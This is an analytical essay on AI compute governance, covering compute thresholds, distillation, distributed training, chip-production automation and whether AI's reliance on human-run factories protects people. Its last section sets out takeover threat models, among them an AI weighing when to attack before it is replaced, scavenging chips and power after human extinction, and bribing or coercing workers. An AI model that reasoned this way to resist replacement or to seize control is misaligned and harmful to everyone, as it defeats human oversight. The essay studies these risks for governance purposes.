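Many AI rules apply only to models whose training used more than a certain amount of compute. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticised such thresholds, arguing that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. For example, Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) outperformed the older Falcon model with 180 billion. Much improvement also comes from better data, fine-tuning and extra computation when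 a model answers, which add little to training compute. Researchers also cannot reliably predict which dangerous abilities will appear at which scale. If governments use thresholds anyway, Hooker recommends updating them as the technology changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more modest use of thresholds. They see compute as a first filter that officials can apply before a model exists to decide which models to examine more closely. Such a filter can flag some harmless models and still be useful. This answers Hooker's point about uncertainty fairly well, but it does not help a treaty that uses compute to decide what to ban.

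Hooker's example is also weaker than the parameter counts suggest. Meta trained the small Llama on much more text, so it used about a fifth of Falcon's training compute, rather than the twentieth that the parameter counts imply. And when algorithms stay the same, more compute reliably improves capability. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and found that a single rate of improvement with compute explained about 91% of the variation in the length of tasks the models could do. They studied only two families, and the gains levelled off a little at the highest levels of compute. Their result suggests that compute predicts capability well in any one year, but poorly over a decade.

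A fixed limit on training compute therefore allows more capable models every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would match one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. To hold capability constant, officials would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by then, less than half the level at which MIRI would now require approval. Aguirre's limit is 1,000 times MIRI's, but in 6.3 years a model trained at MIRI's limit would match one trained at Aguirre's limit today.

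The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that some researchers want to raise this threshold to 10²⁶, because training runs keep growing and more models cross it. The threshold has to keep rising if it is meant to pick out the leading models, but marking a fixed level of danger would require lowering it over time.

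#### More compute at run time

A developer can make up for limited training by letting a model work longer on each problem. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that matching a tenfold increase in training compute takes roughly 10 to 90 times as much compute at run time. These figures are based on older studies, and the trade-off may not hold for every kind of task. A cap on chips also limits this extra computation, because running a model for longer takes chips, while a threshold on training compute doesn't cover it.

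If a cap counted chips in H100-equivalents, designers could still make chips that run AI agents better, because that unit measures capacity for 8-bit calculation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its capacity for 8-bit calculation grew 2.6-fold.

#### Copying from stronger models

Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and made the model much better at competition mathematics. Under MIRI's rules, a cluster with slightly less capacity than 16 H100s would not need to be registered.

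The example is less alarming for a worldwide limit because it relied on models that had already been trained. Alibaba had spent about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the open model, more than MIRI would allow, and Google had trained the teacher. Distillation lets followers catch up with less compute, which helps explain how China's developers stay close to America's with far less of it. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and distillation is probably one reason the gap is so small. But distillation is much less useful for going beyond the best existing model, so if a treaty stopped the leaders, the followers would soon run out of better models to copy.

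#### Training across many sites

Training usually takes place in one data centre because the chips must exchange data constantly. Newer methods let chips exchange data less often, so the work can be spread over ordinary internet connections. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and at the same speed it would have taken nearly two years to reach the threshold for MIRI's ban.

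The machines worked in groups of eight H100s, each group below MIRI's limit for a registered cluster. MIRI would count the groups as one cluster because they worked together over a network, but inspectors would first have to discover this. Software that detects AI training from its use of power and network capacity has reached 95% accuracy in tests with cooperative cloud companies. Ansari notes that accuracy falls when developers split the work between providers, and that nobody has systematically tested such software against deliberate evasion.

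A developer could hide its chips by spreading the work over many sites, but it would still need hundreds of thousands of them to train a leading model. Limits on chip production and records of who buys chips would therefore remain useful even if rules about the size of data centres failed.

#### Falling prices

A fall in the price of running AI models does not mean an equal fall in the compute needed to train one, so reports that AI is rapidly becoming cheaper do not alone show that all these limits are hopeless.

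Prices fall because of better chips, more efficient serving software and competition between sellers, as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Developers can also spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run, or distil one from a large and expensive model. The price then falls while total training compute rises.

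Falling prices matter more for misuse than for how long a cap on new chips would delay dangerous AI. They let people with little money use AI abilities that already exist, and a cap would do little to prevent this because a cheap model needs few chips.

### Limits on research as well as chips

MIRI would address eroding thresholds by restricting AI research too. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, which no fixed supply of chips can guarantee while algorithms keep improving.

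Limits on hardware and research are much stronger together. In the illustrative world where hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the 1,000-fold gain takes 3.4 years. Freezing hardware alone extends this to 6.3 years. If restrictions on research instead cut algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year while hardware kept growing, the gain would take 5.2 years. With both measures, it would take 17 years.

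Algorithm research is harder to police than chip production, because a better algorithm may fit in a short document. If finding new algorithms requires large experiments, limits on chips already slow this research, and banning it adds less. If a few people can make important discoveries on a small cluster, a ban is much more necessary but also much harder to enforce.

Plan A allows this research. Companies would publish what they find, and governments would decide which methods were too dangerous to use. Critics object that publication makes each discovery available to anyone, including secret projects. If someone published a method that needed only modest hardware, controls on large data centres would prevent little. The critics would restrict who may learn of new results, as governments do with nuclear weapons research.

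The AI Futures Project replies that companies have less reason to race for discoveries they cannot keep to themselves. It also hopes that regulators can steer research towards methods that work only with a great deal of compute. But it lists as an open question how much a limit on large experiments would slow software progress. It suggests that if the effect is small, governments may need a different measure, such as a limit on total compute.

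Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* proposes that governments start by banning new AI compute and new fabs, while letting capabilities grow slowly through better software. This would avoid building up a mass of chips that could speed up a race if the deal collapsed. Governments could also reverse the ban fairly easily, since adding chips later is much simpler than persuading owners to destroy them.

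Limiting hardware and relying on better software for progress has two drawbacks. Software leaks to secret projects, which is why Plan A relies on hardware instead. Systems that gain their abilities from more compute may also be safer, because developers can use large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall but leans towards limiting hardware first. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A built mainly on limiting compute would be easier to enforce than its own.

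## How soon could AI and robots run chip production without people?

Chip factories still need people, mostly to maintain and repair machines, and so do the mines, power plants and other suppliers they depend on. Forecasts of when AI could replace all these workers range from the early 2030s to never. AI could raise chip output well before it replaces them all, but estimates of the effect range from a slight speed-up to a doubling of all industrial output every year.

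### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone because people cannot agree on what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work people can. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines AI as self-sufficient if, were everyone to die suddenly, it could use the chips, factories, power plants and robots that exist at that moment to keep making more copies of itself indefinitely.

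An AI operating without people would first have to keep its electricity running. Robots would need to repair power lines, cooling systems and buildings, and replace whatever wore out. For a while, the AI could fit more copies of itself on the same chips by making its software more efficient. After that it would need new hardware, which means mining pure quartz, turning it into wafers, making chips with lithography machines, and building data centres and power plants. Cotra adds in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, that the AI would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

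Even once AI and robots can do all this work, companies must also have deployed them throughout the industry. If people were still maintaining the power grid by hand when they died, even a very capable AI might lose power before it could build robots to replace them. Cotra doubts that deployment would lag capability by more than a couple of years, since AI companies and chipmakers face little regulation and would race to automate. That estimate may be too short for fabs, where a mistake can ruin months of production and managers have good reason to test a new system for a long time.

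In January 2026, Cotra thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In her Planned Obsolescence predictions for the year, she gave it a 2.5% chance by the end of 2026. She thought the most likely route was for AI to improve itself very rapidly and then find a way to run industry with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that companies were making each year. Nothing like this has happened, but Cotra did not expect it to, so its absence is little evidence about her longer forecasts.

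### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's later Planned Obsolescence post, *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, defines three thresholds by how an industry's output would change if people or AI disappeared from it. Let Y(both) be output with both people and AI, Y(AI) output with AI alone, and Y(people) output with people alone.

| Threshold | Condition | What it would mean for chips |
|---|---|---|
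| Adequacy | Y(AI) > 0 | After people leave, the industry still makes some chips, however slowly |
| Parity | Y(AI) ≥ Y(people) | Losing the AI hurts output at least as much as losing the people |
| Supremacy | Y(AI) > Y(both) | Output rises when people leave |

Farming shows why adequacy is hard to reach. Without machinery, farm output would probably fall by well over 90%, but without farmers it would fall by 100%, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle. The two losses add up to more than 100% because farming needs both people and machines. An industry can therefore depend heavily on machines, as chipmaking does, without being close to adequacy. Chess, by contrast, is past supremacy, since a person who helps a chess computer can only make it play worse.

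Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, fabs, the companies that equip fabs, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. AI reaches adequacy in production roughly when it becomes barely self-sufficient. This point may be hard to notice, because no company would hand over a factory to AI that could only just keep it running.

Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, if it has not already, then parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. Production would follow, mainly as companies used AI more widely and built enough robots for it to operate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports her median dates as early 2030 for parity in research and mid-2032 for parity in production. The post gives later medians of its own, early 2031 and late 2034,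 but its 2034 milestone also requires AI to match people at winning wars.

The typical wait between two milestones is shorter than the difference between their medians, because each forecast allows some chance of a very late date. For example, Redwood Research puts the median wait between parity in research and AI that outperforms top experts at about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035, while the medians for those two milestones are about 3.5 years apart.

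These dates are rough. A median of mid-2032 for parity in production seems to imply barely self-sufficient AI by then, since an industry should reach adequacy before parity. Yet Cotra has also described her view as a 50% chance within ten years, which would put the median around 2036. The Redwood post acknowledges that some of its forecasts changed noticeably within a week.

### What people still do in chip production

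In a modern fab, people rarely handle the wafers. Vehicles on overhead tracks carry them between machines, which follow programmed recipes through thousands of steps. People install, maintain and repair the equipment, and engineers work out why some chips fail. AI already helps with parts of this work, such as finding patterns in defects and diagnosing faults in lithography machines.

Repair is harder to automate than production because each fault can be different. A robot might have to open a machine that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, recognise a worn part and replace it without contaminating anything. If it confused two similar seals, it could ruin a large number of wafers. A robot that works well most of the time is therefore less useful in a fab than in a warehouse.

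Chip design is closer to full automation because it happens on computers. Engineers describe what a circuit should do, and software chooses the components, arranges and connects them, and simulates the result. Engineers still decide what to build and how to trade speed against power and cost. Cotra guesses that chip designers are adopting AI tools as fast as they can. AI is also good at work that software can easily check, which includes some chip design. Redwood Research describes AI completing programming projects that would take people months or years by writing tests and then improving its work until it passed them.

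Manufacturing is harder to check than design because a wafer can take months to pass through a fab, and many defects appear only in mass production. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* examines the steps between a finished design and mass production, because their speed affects how quickly better AI chips can help produce the next generation. Even if AI took over all of design tomorrow, new designs would still have to wait for these steps.

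### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk* between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about when AI could become self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

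Lee's main evidence is how slowly working robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's small delivery robots carry lunches around George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though expanding their use seemed to require no major breakthrough. Cotra gives less weight to past robots because their software was far less capable, and she expects AI to become much more intelligent while companies automate physical work.

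#### Robot hands

Lee doubts that today's robots can handle objects nearly as well as people. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers cannot train AI on what a hand feels because they lack the sensors to record it. Others reply that robots can use different senses, much as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

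Cotra thinks the main problem is the robot's software, which fits the history of remote control. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a prosthesis that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These examples show that a simple hand can do skilled work if a capable mind controls it, but not that it can do every job in a fab or work quickly enough to be worth the cost.

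The software is improving. Binder notes that language models can already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Other systems, trained on recordings of people operating machines remotely, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Cotra mentions Google DeepMind videos of robots coping with slight changes in their surroundings. All these tasks are much easier than repairing a lithography machine. If the technology in those videos stopped improving over the next couple of years, Cotra would expect robots to make AI self-sufficient later than she does now.

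#### Durability and repair

Lee thinks robot prototypes are far from being useful workers. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He argues that a robot would not be economical if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor.

Whether an unreliable robot is worth using depends on the cost of repairing it. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. On the same assumptions, a robot that broke down after a week would already have done about $5,000 worth of work, so a company could still profit from it if the repair cost much less than that.

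Self-sufficient AI would have to meet a stricter standard, because robots would have to make all the repairs. Suppose each robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns. If a repair, including making the spare parts, takes 10 hours of robot labour, upkeep uses a tenth of the robots' working time. If it takes 100 hours, the robots can do nothing except repair one another. Figures on breakdowns and repair times would be better evidence of how close present robots are to self-sufficiency than more videos of robots doing short tasks, which show neither.

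#### Unwritten expertise

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. China's experience gives this some support. The country has money, skilled engineers and access to published research, yet its chipmakers remain years behind, although export controls on machines are also responsible.

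Cotra replies first that companies could train AI on this expertise while the experts are still at work, since automating their work would be profitable. Her second reply is that AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first reply seems stronger for chips, because trial and error is slow when each attempt takes months, and an AI trying to keep itself running might not have time for many failures.

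They also disagree about how profitable automating a fab would be. Lee suspects that most routine work there is already automated, so replacing the remaining staff might save only their wages. Cotra and Collier answer that demand for AI chips is far above supply and that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build fabs outside Taiwan. AI that could supply this expertise would be worth much more than the wages it saved. The 2026 chip shortage strengthens their case, although chipmakers may be short of buildings and equipment more than staff.

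#### The length of the supply chain

Self-sufficient AI would need much more than fabs. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing poles to replace cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. Robots might do 99% of such a job, but a person would have to be on site for the rest. These tasks are spread around the world, so the people needed cannot all live in one place. For example, if a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there.

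Collier points out that companies have less reason to automate obscure suppliers than chip factories. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem, much as a single language model can learn to write essays, answer questions and program. Lee expects companies to keep choosing cheaper specialised robots and to hire people for the last few percent of the work. His forecast fits the incentives of an ordinary business, which gains little by replacing its last few workers. If he is right, AI could do nearly all the work for a long time without becoming self-sufficient.

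The number of people AI needs may therefore be more informative than the date when it needs none. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI. She can imagine millions of robots supported by only thousands of people, while Lee thinks the number would stay much higher. Both think AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces years before robots could replace them, and Lee thinks the gap would be a decade or more. If AI needed only a few thousand workers, its dependence on them might protect people less, because it might be able to coerce or recruit that many.

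Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain, count the people it needs and repeat the count over time. She would also watch whether robots' hands improve. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. If companies automated a great deal but bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

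#### Machines that grow like living things

Cotra thinks AI far more intelligent than people could instead direct laboratory research and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently capable AI would probably find some way to become self-sufficient, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop. He compares it to building a mechanical bird, which engineers still cannot do, although they build excellent aeroplanes.

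The timing of this route is the hardest to estimate. Evidence from factory construction and robot sales puts some limit on estimates of how fast the industrial route could go, but there is no similar evidence about what a much more intelligent AI could invent. Cotra is unwilling to give this route a very low probability. If it worked, the AI might not need chip factories, and rules about who runs them would no longer constrain it.

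### How fast companies could build robots

Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months, according to Denain and Rivière (2026) in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI. They warn against assuming this trend will continue, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Companies also made about 570,000 robotic arms that year, but production of arms takes around eight years to double.

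Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots could suddenly do most manual work and demand soared. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant would take only six to ten months. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The existing supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

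If demand soared at the end of 2027, they think companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Five to ten million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. These figures assume that people run the expansion, so production could be higher with capable AI or robots that build robots.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. The Epoch AI figures suggest that 100 million could come sooner. If companies were making 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and output then doubled every year, they would have built another 100 million by the end of 2033, six years after demand took off. But this assumes a robot that already works well, which is the part Lee doubts most.

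### How much faster chip output could grow

AI could increase the supply of chips before it can run chip production without people. An engineer who develops AI for a chip factory in the United States estimated what would happen if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots arrived at the same time. Over the next two or three years, the world's chipmaking capacity would grow by 8.4 to 9.1% a year instead of 7%. Capacity for advanced chips would grow by 16.8 to 18.2% a year instead of 14%, making it 8 to 11% larger after three years than it would be without the AI and robots.

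The engineer got these figures by raising present growth rates by 20 to 30%, and called that adjustment a guess. The reasons behind the adjustment are more persuasive than the figures. Analysing defects faster does not move wafers through a fab faster, and new production processes usually need one to two years of test runs. Fabs also wait 12 to 18 months for lithography machines. Humanoid robots would help little because other machines already do most of the repetitive work.

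The engineer puts ASML's output of EUV lithography machines at about 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. ASML's annual report gives 48 machines for all of 2025, so the quarterly figure is more than five times too high. The annual figure matches forecasts for 2026. *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute* lists analysts' projections of 64 to 67 machines in 2026 and 80 to 85 in 2027, along with an estimate of slightly over 100 a year by the end of the decade.

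The correction makes the machines look scarcer, which supports the engineer's argument. But a rise from 48 to about 65 in one year would be an increase of roughly a third, without the AI the engineer imagines. ASML can evidently expand faster than the chip industry as a whole. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML reach more than 200 machines a year within two years.

The 7% baseline also covers every kind of chip, while AI chips have grown much faster by using better designs and taking a larger share of production. The leading designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output in 2025, so they could expand several times over without new wafer capacity if memory and packaging kept up. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that AI processor supply could grow by 30 to 100%, though the top figure requires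 that there be no bottlenecks anywhere. OpenAI, which would benefit from such growth, funded the research, but the forecast still looks cautious because the computing capacity added each quarter has recently grown by about 150% a year.

A shortage of skilled workers may still limit growth in the longer run. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that this shortage makes it unlikely that manufacturing alone will provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and every chip ran constantly at its peak 8-bit speed, the chips would have performed about 5 × 10³⁴ operations by the end of 2034, a twentieth of that limit. The shortage therefore makes only extraordinary growth unlikely, and Negele and colleagues consider a significant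 expansion plausible. AI that could do the skilled work would raise the limit further.

#### The case for an industrial explosion

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that output could grow far faster once AI can do everything people do. Today, extra factories are of limited use without extra workers. If factories could also make workers, in the form of AI and robots, an economy could use most of its output to expand.

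To estimate the speed, Binder uses American government tables from 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they hold. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. With a single product, the formula is:

g = (1 − a) ÷ b − d

Here *a* is the share of output that production uses up as materials, *b* is the amount of equipment needed to make one unit of output a year, and *d* is the share of equipment that wears out each year. If *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.1, then *g* is about 0.73, and output doubles in just under a year. These numbers are only an illustration, but in the full calculation output also doubles in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Using half of output for people's needs would lengthen the doubling time to 20 months.

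Making robots and AI chips ten times as expensive would barely change the result, because they are a small part of total output. The calculation also assumes no new technology, which makes it conservative in one respect. But it estimates how fast an automated economy might grow by assuming that AI can do all the work and that robots are good enough, so it can't show when such an economy will exist or settle the disagreement between Cotra and Lee.

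The average can also hide a slow industry that every AI chip depends on. The tables have no separate entry for EUV lithography, which relies on a few specialised suppliers. Production of steel and motors could double every year while a shortage of mirrors and lasers for EUV machines limited chip output. New fabs also take years to build, so AI that arrived today would have little effect on the number of fabs at first unless it greatly sped up construction.

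The engineer and Binder disagree less about the first few years than their headline numbers suggest. Binder also modelled the transition from today's economy and found that overall production would take several years to double, because there are few robots and too few machine tools to make more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time, growing 19% a year, and two years the next time. The engineer's estimate covers only the next two or three years, before most of this acceleration.

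Growth on this scale could begin while people were still essential. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could switch to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. Some of those workers would have to learn rare skills or move to remote mines, so the real figure might be lower. But for years, a rule that reserved a few essential tasks for people might do little to slow chip production, even if it kept AI from becoming self-sufficient.

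## Does AI's need for human-run factories protect people?

People still supply the electricity, repairs and chips that AI needs, so an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself. While AI depends on people, this gives them some protection against sudden extinction, but much less against an AI that takes power and keeps its workers alive, and almost none against people who misuse AI.

### The argument from dependence

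Jeffrey Heninger makes the argument in an essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as the whole human race dropping dead at once. Heninger replies that both sides can lose a conflict. Set out in steps, the argument is:

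1. The AI has long-term goals, so it needs to keep running.
2. To keep running, it needs electricity, repairs and, after some years, new chips.
3. At present only people can supply these.
4. An AI that killed or disabled everyone would therefore soon stop running.
5. The AI understands this.
6. So it will not kill or disable everyone until it can manage without them.

Premises 2 and 3 have the most evidence. Heninger estimates that an AI chip lasts five to seven years and notes that much of the knowledge needed to replace it exists only in engineers' heads. An AI would need power and repairs much sooner than new chips. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023), Timothy B. Lee wrote that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would quickly stop working, along with any AI connected to it.

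Extinction might also take longer than Yudkowsky's picture suggests, which would make maintenance more important. Michael Vermeer of RAND and two colleagues studied whether AI could wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer reports that it would be very hard, though not impossible. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, many of them in isolated places. To kill the survivors, an AI would have to keep acting after society collapsed, so the team lists the ability to operate without human support as one of four things it would need. But 800,000 scattered survivors could not run the chip industry. An AI that attacked before it could maintain itself could therefore ruin both civilisation and itself without causing extinction.

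### Goals, mistakes and desperation

Heninger accepts that an AI might have no long-term goals and so no reason to preserve itself, but replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power or kill anyone, since those are mainly ways of securing a long future. This reply is weaker for an AI with a short-term goal, such as winning a war this month, because the AI would not need chips in five years to achieve it.

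An AI could also be good at causing damage but bad at understanding what keeps it running. It might seize data centres and cut off communications without foreseeing that this would leave nobody to repair the cooling. Its dependence on people would not deter it, and it could arrive before an AI capable of careful planning.

An AI that understood its dependence on human-run factories might still attack early if waiting looked worse. Let *s* be the chance that it could survive and rebuild after attacking now. Let *w* be the chance that, if it waited, it would become self-sufficient before anyone shut it down or built a rival. If it cares only about surviving, it should attack when *s* is greater than *w*. If *s* is 10% and *w* is 80%, it should wait. But if it then learns that its developer is about to replace it, *w* might fall to 5%, which would make attacking the better gamble. Dependence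 is therefore less likely to deter an AI that expects to be stopped soon than one that expects to be left running.

Heninger argues that *s* will stay low until the AI has tested its skills. Good robot hands would not be enough, because most people have good hands and still need years to learn a trade. An AI that practised making chips or running a power grid would also be much easier to catch than one that lied about its goals. One commenter objects that Heninger never tries to solve these problems from the AI's point of view and so overlooks partial solutions, most importantly surviving on what people leave behind.

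### How little equipment would be enough?

If everyone died, an AI would need enough equipment to last until it could build a chip fab, but it would not need a working fab right away. It would also inherit everything people had made. The smallest starting point proposed in online debates is an AI on one solar-powered chip with a single remote-controlled robot, which would scavenge more chips and solar panels and build more robots from salvaged parts. A middle estimate is a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. One sceptic doubts that even 10,000 robots would make it easy for an AI to last more than a few years and eventually make new chips.

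The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* gives a much larger figure. In its scenario, an AI secretly takes over one country, builds a robot industry there about as large as the whole world economy, and then attacks everyone else. The industry has to be that large partly to survive retaliation. The post guesses that building it might take about a year, with chip fabs the main difficulty. That looks far too short, since a single new fab takes two to four years even with an experienced human workforce.

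Chips may be the easiest thing to scavenge. Those who think an AI could survive say that chips can last for decades if kept clean and cool. Even if each chip lasted only five years in use, the 20 million H100-equivalents that designers had sold by the end of 2025 could supply an AI that needed 100,000 running at any time for a thousand years, provided that chips in storage did not decay. If the AI needed 10 million at a time, they would last ten years.

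Power is a harder problem. Sceptics reply that without human operators the grid would fail within days and power plants would break down within weeks or months. Solar panels avoid this because they are designed to last 25 to 30 years, but many home systems switch off when the grid does, and a robot would have to rewire them. One Nvidia B300 chip uses about 34 kilowatt-hours a day before cooling, roughly what a large home solar array produces. A hundred thousand of them would need 140 megawatts day and night. One sceptic who had assumed that the AI would rely on the grid conceded that the AI could probably rebuild slowly with independent solar panels.

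The disagreement is therefore largely about how much compute a capable AI needs. If one chip can do as much thinking as one person, solar panels on a few rooftops might be enough to keep an AI running. If controlling each robot takes thousands of chips, the AI needs a large power supply from the start, which requires a lot of maintenance.

Robots would probably be the scarcest resource. Companies made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If those robots built new ones from old car parts, the new robots would probably be less precise than the originals, and any copies they made of themselves might be even less precise.

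An AI might make new chips using methods that human companies reject as too expensive. Electron-beam machines are much simpler than EUV machines and can draw finer patterns, but they are so slow that the AI would need warehouses full of them. The AI would then not need EUV machines, but it would still need pure silicon, specialised chemicals and many other kinds of machine.

Nobody has tested any of these estimates. A modest experiment could measure how long robots can keep a small data centre and its power supply working without anyone touching either. Until someone tries this, the small number of useful robots is the best reason to think an early attack would fail, and that reason weakens each year as more robots are built.

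### Ruling people instead of killing them

AI systems could control the human workers they depend on. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems might plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for essential physical tasks. She adds that they could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed, perhaps in secret.

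An AI might be able to take control while killing few people. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, criticises Vermeer's team for asking only whether AI could kill everyone. It points out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. The example leaves out the German army that had already invaded, and an AI would need some equivalent. Still, conquerors seldom kill most of the population, because they want the country to keep working.

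*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* describes what it calls an overly simple scenario, in which an AI kills 1% of the world's population to frighten the rest into submission. That would be about 80 million people, and if many of them worked in power plants or fabs, the AI would damage its own supply of electricity or chips. Its dependence on human workers would limit which threats it could carry out without harming itself, but wouldn't stop it from making threats.

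#### Buying help

A rogue AI that still depended on human labour would disrupt production less by paying people than by using violence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such an AI could pay people or companies to do tasks for it and secretly influence political leaders. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) argues that AIs could recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property for them. The servers would legally belong to people, so the authorities might not notice anything wrong.

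Lee doubted in 2023 that an AI could find such helpers. People trust old friends and those they meet in person, but an AI has no friends and cannot meet anyone. It would need people to spend months or years working for it while hiding this from their families. Lee compared such an AI to the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible but could not build one alone. The American government built the bomb with tens of thousands of workers, and the president decided how to use it.

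That is a good objection to a plan to build a secret weapon, but a weaker one to a plan to keep getting chips and electricity. A technician who repairs a lithography machine does not need to be loyal to whoever uses the chips, or even know who that is. Front companies have already obtained large numbers of Nvidia servers for Chinese buyers, and most of the people who made those servers did not know where they were going. An AI with money could buy chips and electricity in the same way.

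Heninger argues that an AI relying on enslavement or perfect persuasion would need to use it on all the relevant workers, who live in many countries and hold different beliefs. But those workers already take instructions from employers and governments, so an AI that controlled a few hundred executives and officials might not have to persuade the workers.

#### Forcing people to work

*The Silicon Leash*, a post on a personal blog, argues that force would fail in chip factories because an AI could not get the knowledge it needs from unwilling experts. The post reports that more than 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre chips worked in 2025, compared with about 50% of Samsung's, although both companies use the same lithography machines. Engineers for TSMC's Arizona fab also train in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months. The post concludes that an AI would need people's cooperation for at least 10 to 20 years.

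Those figures suggest that chipmaking skill is hard to copy, but not that people stop using it when they are frightened. Andrei Tupolev designed a successful Soviet bomber while a prisoner. Fab workers might have more ways to resist than he did, since a small deliberate error could ruin a batch of wafers and look like an accident. An AI that ruled by force might still get enough chips, though probably fewer than one that paid well.

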